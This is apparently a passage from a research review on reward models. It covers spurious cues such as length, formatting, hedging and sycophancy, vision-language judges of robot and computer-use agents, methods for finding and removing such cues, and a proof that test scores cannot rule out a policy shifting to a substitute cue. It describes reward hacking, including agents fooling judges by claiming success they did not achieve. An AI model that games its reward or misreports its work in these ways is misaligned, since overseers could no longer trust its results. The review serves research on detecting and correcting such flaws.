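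Robot datasets consist mostly of successful demonstrations, which may explain some of this optimism. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) had vision-language models rate robot runs from 1 (no success) to 5 (perfect). The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL was off by 1.03 points on average. Fine-tuning it on mostly successful runs increased the error to 1.45 points. The researchers also made artificial failures by changing a video's instruction or cutting the video short, and adding these to the same data reduced the error to 0.85 points.

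The test favors this method because the same procedure produced many of the test's failures. On 1,000 runs with natural successes and failures, the artificial failures made almost no difference. Still, the backbone was the same each time, so the increase to 1.45 points must come from the fine-tuning data.

In simulation, policies trained on more accurate reward models also tended to succeed more often (a correlation of 0.83). Lee and colleagues then trained a real robot arm with three sources of reward and tested it 20 times on each task.

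| Source of reward | Move a toy monkey | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Human | 75% | 90% |

With so few trials, the gap between RoboReward and human rewards could partly be chance. The accuracy measure also treats scores that are too high the same as scores that are too low, although the game experiments suggest that overly high scores do more damage.

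*RoboReward* and *Large Reward Models* (2026) both describe successful vision-language rewards. Those in *Large Reward Models* improved a policy on four real-robot tasks. But *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) describes how paraphrasing an instruction can change such a reward for the same run.

### Agents that use computers

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 vision-language models as judges of agents that operate computers and phones. The judges received the last five screenshots of a run and the agent's written reasoning and actions. They wrongly accepted three times as many runs as they wrongly rejected, although only 57% of the 1,019 runs were failures. The most accurate judge, Claude Opus 4.8, was right 89.7% of the time overall but only 69.7% on a set of hard cases, where rejecting every run would have been equally accurate.

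Much of the leniency seems to come from the agent's account of what it did. Removing all the written reasoning and actions changed 22.7% of the verdicts. Selecting different screenshots changed only 5% to 7%, no more than running the same judge again with random sampling. Sun and colleagues conclude that an agent can fool a judge by claiming success.

That is plausible, but the written record also contains real evidence, and accuracy fell by 7.2 points without it. Removing the reasoning while keeping the actions changed about half as many verdicts. A more direct test would change only the agent's final claim. *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) avoids the problem by judging only a video of the screen.

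Every judge's most common error was accepting unfinished tasks, and a majority vote of the top three improved accuracy by only about a point. So different backbones share this error, like the four models that Rentschler and Roberts combined. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that an expert rechecked 30 runs from another benchmark and found 8 that its human annotators had wrongly accepted. Since people make this error too, some of the leniency may come from how hard it is to notice a missing step.

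An imperfect judge can still be useful for training. In *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026), training on a vision-language model's raw verdicts raised success rates by about 7.5 percentage points, and correcting for the judge's errors added another 5.1. *SeekJudge* (2026) describes a judge that matched or beat hand-written checks when used as a training reward. Those checks can also be wrong, and when one disagreed with a different model judge, human reviewers more often agreed with the model.

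It is less clear how reliable these judges remain over long training, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) calls an open challenge. The risk may be greater if the agent and the judge are the same model, as they were for some web tasks in the training of UI-TARS-2, according to *CUARewardBench* (2025).

### Judging an answer without the image

A reward model for answers about images receives an image, a question and an answer. In *The Devil Is in the Details*, Li, Wen and colleagues (2025) built such models by adding a linear reward head to the vision-language model InternVL2-8B. They trained one on each of three preference datasets, then measured how much the images mattered.

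With images, the reward models averaged 91.4% accuracy on held-out pairs from their own dataset. Removing the images from both training and testing lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points. Removing them only at test time lowered it by 2.8 points, so even the models trained with images hardly relied on them. On the other two datasets, accuracy averaged just 68.1%, about 23 points lower than on their own.

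The dataset POVID is an extreme case. A reward model trained on it was 100% accurate on its own test pairs but 47.8% accurate on pairs from another dataset, slightly worse than guessing. POVID's rejected answers are good answers with invented details added. These details often have little to do with the question, so a reward model can recognize them from the text alone. A text-only model remained highly accurate after the researchers balanced the lengths of good and bad answers, so length explains little of its accuracy.

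To measure how much a reward model with images relies on text, Li and colleagues split the pairs from unfamiliar datasets by whether a text-only reward model got them right. The model with images was on average 39.5 points less accurate on the pairs that the text-only model got wrong than on the rest. This gap probably overstates the reliance on text, since some pairs may be hard for both models.

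The weakness also affected which answers the reward models selected. When the POVID model picked the best of 64 answers, the score on one benchmark fell to 69.6, from 73.3 without selection. The reward model trained on VLFeedback, which has preference labels from GPT-4V, raised the score to 80.5.

Since all three reward models had the same backbone, the differences between them come from the data. The amount of data mattered little, since training on only 3,000 of VLFeedback's 79,000 prompts still led to better accuracy on unfamiliar data than training on either of the other datasets. But the backbone may affect how easily a reward model picks up visual cues. Dividing images into more pieces, which gives the model finer detail, modestly improved accuracy on unfamiliar data for two of the three datasets.

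Li and colleagues also changed how much each training pair counts. They trained a text-only model alongside the main one and weighted the main model's loss on each pair by

Lₜ / (L + Lₜ),

where L is the main model's loss and Lₜ is the text-only model's. If both losses are 0.1, the weight is 0.5. If the text-only loss is 1.9, it rises to 0.95, so pairs that require the image count for more. Accuracy on unfamiliar data rose from 68.1% to 78.5%, while accuracy on familiar data fell by about a point. The backbone and the preference pairs were the same as before, so ordinary training had left useful visual information unused.

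## How are spurious cues found and removed?

Researchers can find spurious cues by editing answers and checking how the reward changes, or by searching preference data for patterns that predict which answer people chose. Developers can then change the data, the training or the finished reward model to remove them. These remedies work best on cues that are easy to isolate, such as length and formatting. Agreement with the user is much harder to remove because it often accompanies correct answers. Many of the corrected reward models have passed benchmark tests but have not been used to train a policy.

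### Finding cues that nobody named in advance

Many searches start from a list of suspected cues. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 Turbo label the texts in an Anthropic preference dataset for 19 features, such as helpfulness, harmlessness and eloquence. They then used a regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a DeBERTa model's reward before and after the model was trained on this dataset. Eloquence added 1.40 points before and 0.81 after. This training therefore weakened an existing preference for eloquent text, which could have come from the backbone or from earlier reward training on other datasets. A regression like this cannot reveal a cue that is missing from the list.

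Exhaustive token search needs no list, but it covers only single words. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RewardExplainer*, trained a language model, the explainer, to suggest reasons for the scores of whole answers. Their method has four steps:

1. The explainer receives two answers to the same prompt and suggests behaviors that are more evident in the one with the higher reward, such as restating an equation before solving it.
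2. Another language model adds the behavior to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible.
3. The reward model scores both edited answers. A suggestion passes if the addition raises the reward and the removal lowers it.
4. The researchers train the explainer to favor suggestions that passed over those that failed, so that it makes better ones for new pairs.

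In one example, the prompt states that FM systems are used for entertainment and then asks what is used for entertainment. Adding "According to the statement" to a bare correct answer raised its reward from −1.82 to −0.62. Removing the phrase from a longer answer lowered the reward from 2.27 to 0.86. The phrase adds no information, but a gain of 1.2 points corresponds to a predicted preference of 77% for the answer that includes it.

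On new pairs, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's suggestions passed in both directions, depending on the models involved, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. More than half of the suggestions fail, so a developer would need to test each one before acting on it.

He and colleagues then applied the explainer to 50 pairs scored by a Mistral-based reward model and found six likely cues: padding, polished wording, repeating the user's details, bringing in related topics, assertive wording, and precise-sounding statements of uncertainty, such as "with roughly 80–90% confidence" added to an estimate. The vague hedges that Fein and colleagues tested mostly lowered the reward, so the form of a hedge may matter more than its meaning.

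This search is only partly open-ended, because the explainer's training data included two datasets that cover known kinds of reward hacking, and a language model helped filter out behaviors that matter for quality. The method also misses any cue that both answers in a pair share, and it works poorly for cues that an editor cannot change without changing the content.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) searches the data instead. A language model reads batches of examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false. A second language model checks that the code matches its description. The code then runs on every example, and a statistical test shows whether the pattern predicts the label. To filter out coincidences, *UNMASK* keeps only patterns that pass the test again on a separate part of the data.

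They measure the strength of a pattern by its odds ratio:

odds ratio = ( preferred with pattern / rejected with pattern ) / ( preferred without / rejected without ).

If 40 preferred and 20 rejected answers contain a list, while 60 preferred and 80 rejected answers do not, the odds ratio is (40/20) / (60/80), or about 2.7.

Ravuru and Srivastava applied this search to RewardBench 2 and found several familiar cues. In the Focus subset, nine of the ten leading patterns concerned the answer's structure rather than particular words, and length and formatting were typical of rejected answers. Markdown headers were a leading pattern for factual questions. Length also predicted the label in the test with several equally good answers (odds ratio 2.0). For instructions with precise constraints, none of the 95 candidate patterns survived.

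A pattern with a high odds ratio may not be spurious, and a model may not rely on it. In the safety part, apologetic refusals had an odds ratio of 161 and were always the preferred answer, but refusing may be the right response to a harmful request. Ravuru and Srivastava tested reliance in classifiers trained on MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They edited each pattern out of the text and measured how the prediction changed. A classifier built on the pretrained model BERT relied on 9 of 10 patterns, while one built on RoBERTa relied on 6. One pattern with an odds ratio of 10 affected neither classifier.

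Both classifiers had the same training data, so the difference must come from their backbones. But a backbone that reduces reliance on one cue may not reduce reliance on another. On a dataset of toxic comments, RoBERTa's accuracy for the group of comments it handled worst was 55.7%, compared with 59.0% for BERT.

The researchers did not run the editing test on a reward model, so their results describe cues that a reward model could use to do well on RewardBench 2. Their method also cannot find flattery, vagueness or anything else that is hard to write as a simple rule about the text. A developer could learn more by testing the patterns it finds with edits like those of He and colleagues.

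### Changing the preference data

The oldest remedy is to balance the data. For length, this worked on only two of the three datasets Singhal and colleagues tried. Balancing also discards data and works only for features a developer can measure.

Another option is to train on altered pairs. He and colleagues kept the preferred answer in each pair, rewrote the rejected one to include one of their six cues, and trained three reward models further on the results. Accuracy on a benchmark of reward hacks rose from 70.2% to 77.8% for a Llama-based model, from 70.2% to 78.7% for the Mistral-based one and from 76.9% to 78.0% for a Qwen-based one. But training on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised accuracy to 74.8%, 76.2% and 77.6%, respectively, so more than half of each gain came from further training alone.

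Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, add pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue. They call these pairs ties, and a coin flip determines which answer counts as preferred. If the reward model's scores for the two answers differ by m, the expected loss is

−½ · [ log σ(m) + log σ(−m) ],

which is lowest when m = 0. With a linear head, the gradient is

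½ · tanh(m/2) · d,

where d is the difference between the two representations. Training on a tie therefore pulls the two scores together. The pull is stronger the further apart they are, and a tie whose answers already have equal scores has no effect.

The researchers developed this method for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For the simple policies in their analysis, the DPO loss has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss with a linear head, so the argument also applies to reward models.

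They argue that a cue will usually keep some weight even with unlimited data, either because preferred answers contain more of it or because it correlates with quality. The earlier example with q and c is an exception because people there judge by quality alone. Suppose they also like the cue a little, so that the answer with the cue wins 70% of the time instead of 60%, while the other figures stay the same. The loss is lowest when the effect of quality is 1.28 and that of the cue is 0.66, and more data of the same kind will not change that. Adding one tie per ordinary pair lowers the cue's effect to 0.25, and adding three lowers it to 0.11. The effect of quality rises slightly, to 1.32 and 1.35 respectively.

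Training on so many extra pairs takes a lot of compute. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) therefore train once without ties, measure the gap m for every candidate tie, and add only those with the largest gaps. In both simple linear models and language models, this reduced reliance on the cue about as much as adding a larger number of randomly chosen ties.

The selective version makes ties by applying a known edit to the cue in an existing answer, so the developer has to know what the cue is. *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) describes a way to find ties automatically by looking for answers that agree on the facts but differ in style. Either way, the ties depend on accurately judging that both answers are equally good. A commenter on the post *Tie training can make DPO RLHF trained AIs generalize better* raised this problem. If careful judges share some of the errors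 of hasty ones, ties based on their judgment can remove only the errors that careful judges avoid.

### Reweighting pairs with susceptibilities

Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, change how much each preference pair counts without changing the pairs themselves. They first trained a reward model in the usual way on the Skywork data, with Gemma 2 9B as the backbone. Then they sampled many sets of weights close to the trained ones and recorded the loss of each set on every training pair and on RM-Bench. RM-Bench has an easy part, where the correct answer is longer or has more formatting than the wrong one, and a hard part, where the reverse is true.

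The susceptibility of a benchmark loss φ to training pair j is

χⱼ = −Cov( φ, ℓⱼ − L ),

where ℓⱼ is the loss on that pair, L is the average training loss, and the covariance is over the sampled settings. If the settings that do better than usual on a pair also do better on the hard questions, χⱼ is negative for the hard loss, and giving the pair more weight should lower that loss. The researchers calculated the weights that would lower the hard loss while raising the easy loss, then trained a new reward model with them.

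On RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 42.4% to 56.6% on hard questions and fell from 87.6% to 73.6% on easy ones, leaving the overall average almost unchanged. A preference for length and formatting helps on the easy questions, so the fall there may not reflect a loss of ability. Accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. A version with separate targets for different kinds of question, such as chat and code, gained 10.2 points on hard questions and lost only 5.6 on easy ones, but lost 4.3 points on RewardBench 2.

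RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, so some improvement on its hard questions was to be expected. The cue may also persist in kinds of text the benchmark doesn't include. However, the developer only has to find a benchmark in which the cue conflicts with quality, without having to name the cue. The developer can also inspect the weights. Wang and colleagues traced a drop in accuracy on safety questions to a small class of training pairs and confirmed this with a further experiment.

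The weights calculated with Gemma 2 9B also reduced the bias in reward models built on Gemma 2 2B and 27B, but they worked less well for Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that the weights mostly reflect the preference data, but the best weights depend partly on the backbone.

### Separating quality from the cue during training

A developer can also try to keep the cue in a separate part of the reward model. According to Yang and colleagues, ODIN, a method from 2024, splits the reward head into one part for quality and one for length. The developer can then train the policy on the quality part alone. This requires a cue that the developer knows about and can measure.

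Yang and colleagues designed a method called CausalRM for cues that nobody has named. An encoder turns the backbone's representation h into two vectors, z for what should determine the reward and n for everything else. The reward head receives only z. The training loss combines the usual preference loss with several other terms:

- One limits how much information z carries, so that it holds little beyond what predicts the preference labels.
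- Another requires a decoder to reconstruct h from z and n together, so that information left out of z has somewhere to go.
- A second head learns to predict the preferred answer from n. During training, the sign of its gradient is reversed before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make this prediction fail.

According to Yang and colleagues, the resulting rewards depended less on length and sycophancy. Policies they trained on these rewards with reinforcement learning also did better on math and dialogue than policies trained with other reward models.

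However, this loss does not distinguish a spurious cue from quality. If people prefer longer answers, length helps predict the labels. The preference loss therefore favors keeping length in z, and the second head's reversed gradient pushes it out of n. The limit on information may remove weak cues, but a cue that predicts the labels well could survive.

In *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove that if a spurious cue such as length is measurable and varies enough, a model can recover the part of the representation that is independent of it. But quality is rarely independent of length. Thorough answers tend to be longer, so a reward model that uses only the part independent of length could fail to recognize thoroughness.

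If the cue is unknown, Ng and colleagues use differences between labelers. Suppose one labeler relies on correctness, clarity and length, and another on correctness, clarity and politeness. A model can then recover correctness and clarity because both labelers rely on them. The proof requires that every labeler cares about every aspect of quality and that they don't all share the same spurious preference. If they all favor a confident tone, the method will treat confidence as part of quality.

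### Removing a direction from the finished model

Null-space projection changes a finished reward model without retraining it. Fein and colleagues collected the final-layer representations of answers with a cue, h⁺, and of matching answers without it, h⁻. The direction of the cue is the difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1:

p = ( mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻ ) / ‖ mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻ ‖.

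For length, they used the padded and the original versions of the correct GSM8K solutions. When the reward model scores a new answer, its representation h becomes

h′ = h − α · (p · h) · p.

The product p · h measures how far the representation extends in the cue's direction. With α = 1, the projection removes this component completely. If the head is linear with weights w, the reward changes by −α · (p · h) · (w · p), so removing a direction orthogonal to w doesn't change the reward.

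Projecting out a cue's direction also removes any other information along that direction. Suppose two answers differ only in quality, and the head responds only to quality. If the cue's direction is perpendicular to the quality direction, projection leaves the reward gap between the answers unchanged. If the cosine between the two directions is 0.6, the gap shrinks by 0.6², or 36%, and if the directions coincide, the gap disappears.

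The DeBERTa reward model improved most clearly. On RewardBench 2, its correlation between length and reward fell from 0.611 to 0.067, although the direction came only from math solutions. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. This model penalizes length only in some kinds of text, so it is hard to say what a complete correction would look like.

Removing the length cue lowered the five reward models' mean accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%, while removing the hedging cue left it at 70.1%. Removing the length, hedging and position cues together also gave 69.3%. Fein and colleagues call these results no worse than the original, but they allowed a generous margin of up to 5 points of loss.

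The length correction was also tested by picking the best of 64 answers. Among answers to the same open-ended prompt, the average size of the correlation between length and reward fell from 0.10 to 0.04. On math problems, it fell from 0.076 to 0.007, and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

Projection weakened the preference for direct answers over hedged ones. Afterward, every reward model tended to prefer the direct phrasing on questions it ranked correctly and the hedged phrasing on the others. Projection also clearly reduced the differences by position in three of the five models.

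Removing too much can destroy useful information. Fein and colleagues also removed the directions for their three confidence labels. The table shows the correlation between a reward model's preferred label and whether its choice is correct.

| Reward model | Unchanged | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.01 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
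| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.06 |

The best strength differs between models, so a developer needs labeled test questions to choose it.

Projection could not reduce sycophancy, here meaning agreement with users' wrong suggestions, without also reducing agreement with correct ones or causing other problems. Fein and colleagues explain that agreement shares a direction with useful signals in the reward model. This is plausible because agreeing with a user who is right also means giving the right answer. To correct the bias, a reward model would have to treat agreement differently depending on whether the user is right, and removing a single direction cannot do that. They also class sensitivity to particular models' writing styles as too complex for this kind of correction.

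### Switching off neurons and features

Other methods change activations inside the network, before they reach the reward head. In a method called CIRM, Shinoda and colleagues fixed each neuron they had linked to length, formatting or other surface cues at its median value over 500 examples. Differences in these cues between two answers then no longer affect those neurons. CIRM changes less than 2% of all neurons.

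Its effects on benchmarks were small and mixed. On the hard questions in RM-Bench, accuracy rose from 45.7% to 47.6% for the Gemma-based reward model GRM but fell from 49.8% to 49.0% for the Llama-based FsfairX. Methods that adjust only the final score for length had much larger effects and sometimes overcorrected. One such method estimates how reward varies with length and subtracts the trend. It raised FsfairX's accuracy on hard questions to 80.1% but lowered its accuracy on easy ones from 88.4% to 59.6%, because the reward model now favored plainer answers.

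A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so *SteerRM* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses a sparse autoencoder. This network converts a layer's activations into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once, and then reconstructs the activations from them. Sun, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 answers in both Markdown and plain text, with the same wording, and picked the ten features that responded most strongly and consistently to the Markdown. When the reward model scores an answer, the method sets these features to zero and passes on the reconstructed activations.

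Across six reward models with Llama 3.1 8B backbones, accuracy on RM-Bench rose by an average of 7.3 points on hard questions, but fell by 5.1 points on easy questions and by 1 point on questions where both answers have the same style. Some of these changes may come from imperfect reconstruction, which can shift a score by about a point even when no feature is switched off.

For comparison, Sun and colleagues subtracted the average activation difference between Markdown and plain text from the model's activations, and overall accuracy fell from around 70% to between 48% and 60%. Fein and colleagues also computed a direction from average differences, but had much better results. They removed only each answer's own component in that direction, and only from the final representation, which leaves the earlier processing intact.

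These experiments suggest that the backbone supplies the features, while reward training influences how much each reward model relies on them. The sparse autoencoder was built for the original Llama 3.1 8B, so features for Markdown exist before reward training. Switching off the ten features that Sun and colleagues found with a Skywork reward model also raised accuracy on hard questions in the other five reward models. But in the Tulu reward model, it lowered accuracy on easy questions from 91.9% to 54.2% and overall accuracy from 66.5% to 60.0%.

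### Requirements, costs and tests on policies

Remedies differ in how much a developer has to know about the spurious cue beforehand. Correcting a known cue often takes less work, but it leaves unnoticed cues in place.

| Remedy | Needed beforehand | Main cost | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered pairs (He and colleagues) | A judgment of which behaviors are irrelevant to quality | Rewriting answers and further training | Benchmarks |
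| Ties (Moya and colleagues) | Equally good answers that differ in the cue | Extra training pairs | Policies trained with DPO |
| Susceptibilities (Wang and colleagues) | A benchmark where cue and quality conflict | Sampling and a second training run | Benchmarks |
| CausalRM (Yang and colleagues) | No named cue | A more complex training procedure | Policies trained with reinforcement learning |
| Null-space projection (Fein and colleagues) | Matching answers with and without the cue | Very little | Benchmarks and best-of-64 |
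| CIRM (Shinoda and colleagues) | A measurable cue | A search for the right neurons | Policies trained with DPO |
| SteerRM (Sun and colleagues) | Matching answers and a sparse autoencoder for the backbone | Extra computation for every score | Benchmarks |

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and combine it with other reward models, as in an ensemble, or add a reward for avoiding a known flaw, as with ArtifactReward.

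Shinoda and colleagues compared how corrections affect a policy. They used reward models to pick the best and worst of five answers to each of about 60,000 prompts, then trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4 Turbo judged the policy's answers against its own. An adjusted win rate corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers.

| Reward model | Win rate | Adjusted win rate | Average length |
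|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 32.1% | 26.1% | 1,968 |
| FsfairX | 49.7% | 37.8% | 2,368 |
| FsfairX with CIRM | 51.2% | 39.5% | 2,345 |
| FsfairX with a length penalty | 46.9% | 44.0% | 1,881 |
| INF (70B) | 49.6% | 40.6% | 2,201 |

CIRM improved both win rates slightly, but the policy's answers were still almost as long as without it. The length penalty, which subtracts one point of reward per 1,000 characters, kept the answers short and gave the best adjusted win rate, although the ordinary win rate fell. INF had the highest accuracy on both reward model benchmarks, yet the policy trained on its choices did not clearly beat the one trained with the much smaller corrected model.

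## How can one tell whether a cue was removed or replaced by another?

To tell whether a correction removed a cue or replaced it with another, a developer has to train a policy on the corrected reward, or at least use that reward to select answers, and then measure the quality of the answers and the other cues in them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows in an experiment that removing the reward for one cue can move a policy toward another without making its answers better, and proves that no score computed on a fixed test set can rule this out.

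### Why suppressing one cue can strengthen another

Cues often occur together in a policy's answers. For example, language models tend to hedge when they are unsure, which makes their answers longer. A length penalty therefore also discourages hedging, and many reward models already score hedged answers lower. In a reward model that favors long answers, the bonus for length may offset part of the penalty for hedging, so removing the bonus would expose hedged answers to the full penalty.

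The covariance approximation in Wang and colleagues' forecasting study implies that a length penalty affects every feature that varies with length in the policy's own answers to a prompt. But a test set usually contains answers from other models, in which length and hedging may be unrelated.

Lamparth and colleagues point to a precedent in image classifiers. Li, Evtimov and colleagues found in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023) that training a classifier not to rely on one labeled cue made it rely more on another that nobody had labeled.

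### The length-penalty experiment

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model, with Skywork-Llama-8B, one of the five reward models from the tests by Fein and colleagues, where it strongly penalized hedging. For an answer of n tokens, the policy received

r(x, y) − λ · n / 100,

with λ set to 0, 4 or 8. At λ = 8, making an answer 34 tokens shorter is worth 2.7 points. The researchers ran the training four times for each value, with different random seeds. Each run took 600 steps on prompts from the preference dataset UltraFeedback. The policy wrote four answers to each prompt, and training made those that scored above the group's average likelier.

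The policies then answered 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from TriviaQA and gave a probability that each answer was right. They also answered 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and were given a sycophancy test in which the user questions the policy's answer.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
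| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
| Right answers changed to wrong ones after the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and MMLU accuracy did not change. But at λ = 8 the policy got far fewer trivia questions right and stated slightly higher confidence, and its confidence became a worse guide to which answers were right. These changes were all statistically significant, while most of those at λ = 4 were not. Sycophancy showed no clear trend.

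Leng and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on a learned reward can by itself make a chatbot overconfident, so the runs without a penalty serve as a control. Here, 600 steps with the same reward model and λ = 0 did not change trivia accuracy or confidence. The penalty therefore caused the later changes.

It is less clear how the penalty caused these changes. Lamparth and colleagues argue that the policy could no longer hedge without losing reward, so it earned reward by sounding confident instead. But average confidence rose by only 4 points while accuracy fell by 15, so most of the growth in the gap between them came from wrong answers. The penalty may have made the policy worse at open-ended questions for some other reason. The researchers did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to this policy's more confident answers, and they did not count refusals. The size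 of the drop in accuracy is also uncertain, since the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29% to 52%.

### Five possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the corrected reward with one trained on the original reward. The classification depends on whether the answers improved and whether the average amount of any other spurious cue changed.

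| Outcome | Quality of the answers | Other spurious cues |
|---|---|---|
| Success | Rises | No change |
| Success with side effects | Rises | At least one changes |
| Substitution | Stays the same or falls | At least one changes |
| Overcorrection | Falls | No change |
| No effect | Stays the same | No change |

Under the definitions, the run at λ = 8 counts as substitution, with trivia accuracy as the measure of quality and stated confidence as the other cue. This holds whatever the mechanism was, because the definitions require only that confidence changed, not that the policy earned reward through it.

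Overcorrection can happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker version would improve the answers. It can also happen because the cue carries real information about quality, as length does when a question needs a thorough answer. In that case, even a weak correction may do harm.

The definitions use averages, so they miss changes that cancel out. A policy that became more confident on hard questions and equally less confident on easy ones would count as unchanged.

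### Two corrections with the same test scores

An invented example shows how a test set can miss substitution. Suppose a reward model adds 0.8 points if an answer is correct, 0.5 if it is long and 0.5 if it is confident. Every test pair has one correct and one wrong answer, and coin flips decide whether each answer is long or short and whether it is confident or hedged. The reward model ranks 94% of the pairs correctly, failing only when the wrong answer is both longer and more confident than the correct one.

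A developer tries two corrections to a reward model. Correction A removes the bonuses for length and confidence, and correction B removes only the length bonus. With either one, the model ranks every test pair correctly and its scores no longer correlate with length.

Now suppose the policy is given a question it cannot answer. Half of its answers are long and hedged, half are short and confident, and all are wrong. The table shows the best policy for each reward at β = 0.25.

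| Reward | Test accuracy | Correlation with length | Share of confident wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 94% | 0.47 | 50% |
| Correction A | 100% | 0 | 50% |
| Correction B | 100% | 0 | 88% |

The original reward gives confident and hedged answers 0.5 points each, so their shares stay equal. Correction B still gives confident answers 0.5 points but gives hedged ones none, which multiplies the odds of a confident answer by exp(0.5/0.25), or about 7.4.

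The developer could distinguish the two corrections by also measuring how the reward correlates with confidence on the test set. But that would not reveal what correction B does to a given policy. Suppose another policy's answers are initially split equally among the four combinations of long or short and confident or hedged. The original reward already makes 88% of this policy's answers confident, and correction B leaves that share at 88%. So the same correction makes one policy more confident but not the other. No measurement on the test set can distinguish these cases, because it contains neither policy's answers.

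### The impossibility result

Lamparth and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any strength of the KL penalty, they construct four starting policies that share a test set, reward model, correction and true reward. Every score computed from the test set is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true reward. Yet one case ends in success, one in success with side effects, one in substitution and one in overcorrection.

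The proof describes an answer by three numbers: the amount y₁ of the cue to be removed, the amount y₂ of another spurious cue, and the quality y₃. The reward model scores the answer y₁ + y₂ + y₃, and the correction removes the y₁ term. In the test set, the three numbers are independent. In the starting policy's answers, each is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, but they can be correlated.

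For rewards of this form, the formula for the best policy shifts the averages and leaves the spread alone. If the reward gives weight wₖ to yₖ, and ρⱼₖ is the correlation between yⱼ and yₖ in the starting policy (1 when j = k), the new average of yⱼ is

( ρⱼ₁·w₁ + ρⱼ₂·w₂ + ρⱼ₃·w₃ ) / β.

The correction lowers w₁ from 1 to 0, so it changes the average of yⱼ by −ρⱼ₁/β. With β = 1, the four starting policies give these results:

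| Correlation of y₁ with the other cue | Correlation of y₁ with quality | Change in the other cue | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Success with side effects |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 | Substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The test scores must be the same, because only the starting policy differs. In the third row, the other cue becomes rarer, which the definition also counts as substitution. If the correlation were −0.5 instead of 0.5, that cue would become more common and the rest of the proof would stay the same.

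The result assumes that rewards and cues have upper and lower limits, so the full proof cuts off the far ends of the bell curves. It also assumes that no cue is redundant, that each can vary while the others stay fixed, and that the policy reaches the exact optimum of the training objective, which real training often does not. The most important assumption is that the test answers do not come from the starting policy. If they do, and the developer knows β, weighting each answer by exp(r/β) estimates what the trained policy will do. This estimate becomes unreliable when training favors answers that the starting policy rarely writes.

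The theorem is hard to dispute, since a score computed without the starting policy cannot depend on it. But it shows only that test scores cannot guarantee an outcome, and they may still help predict one. Lamparth and colleagues cite *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2025), in which Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models on labels with different amounts of noise. The rank correlation between benchmark accuracy and the resulting policies' performance was 0.75 with best-of-n and 0.61 with reinforcement learning.

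Rankings also don't show changes in the scale of the scores. If a correction halves every score, the reward model still ranks all answers the same way, but the optimal policy changes as if the KL penalty coefficient β had doubled. A developer could mistake this weaker optimization for the removal of a cue.

According to a second theorem, one can identify the outcome by measuring the true quality and all the spurious cues in both policies' answers. This follows almost directly from the definitions. In practice, nobody has a perfect measure of quality or a complete list of cues.

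### Testing published remedies again

Lamparth and colleagues also tested two existing length corrections on the five reward models. One was the null-space projection of Fein and colleagues. The other, from *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), subtracts a smooth curve fitted to the relation between length and reward. Each reward model picked the best of 64 answers from a small Llama model.

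Across the pooled answers to all the open-ended prompts, the curve reduced the average size of the correlation between length and reward from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and among those answers it rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation went from 0.065 to −0.138, so a mild preference for long answers became a stronger one for short answers. On math problems, the accuracy of the answers that AllenAI-Llama-8B picked fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

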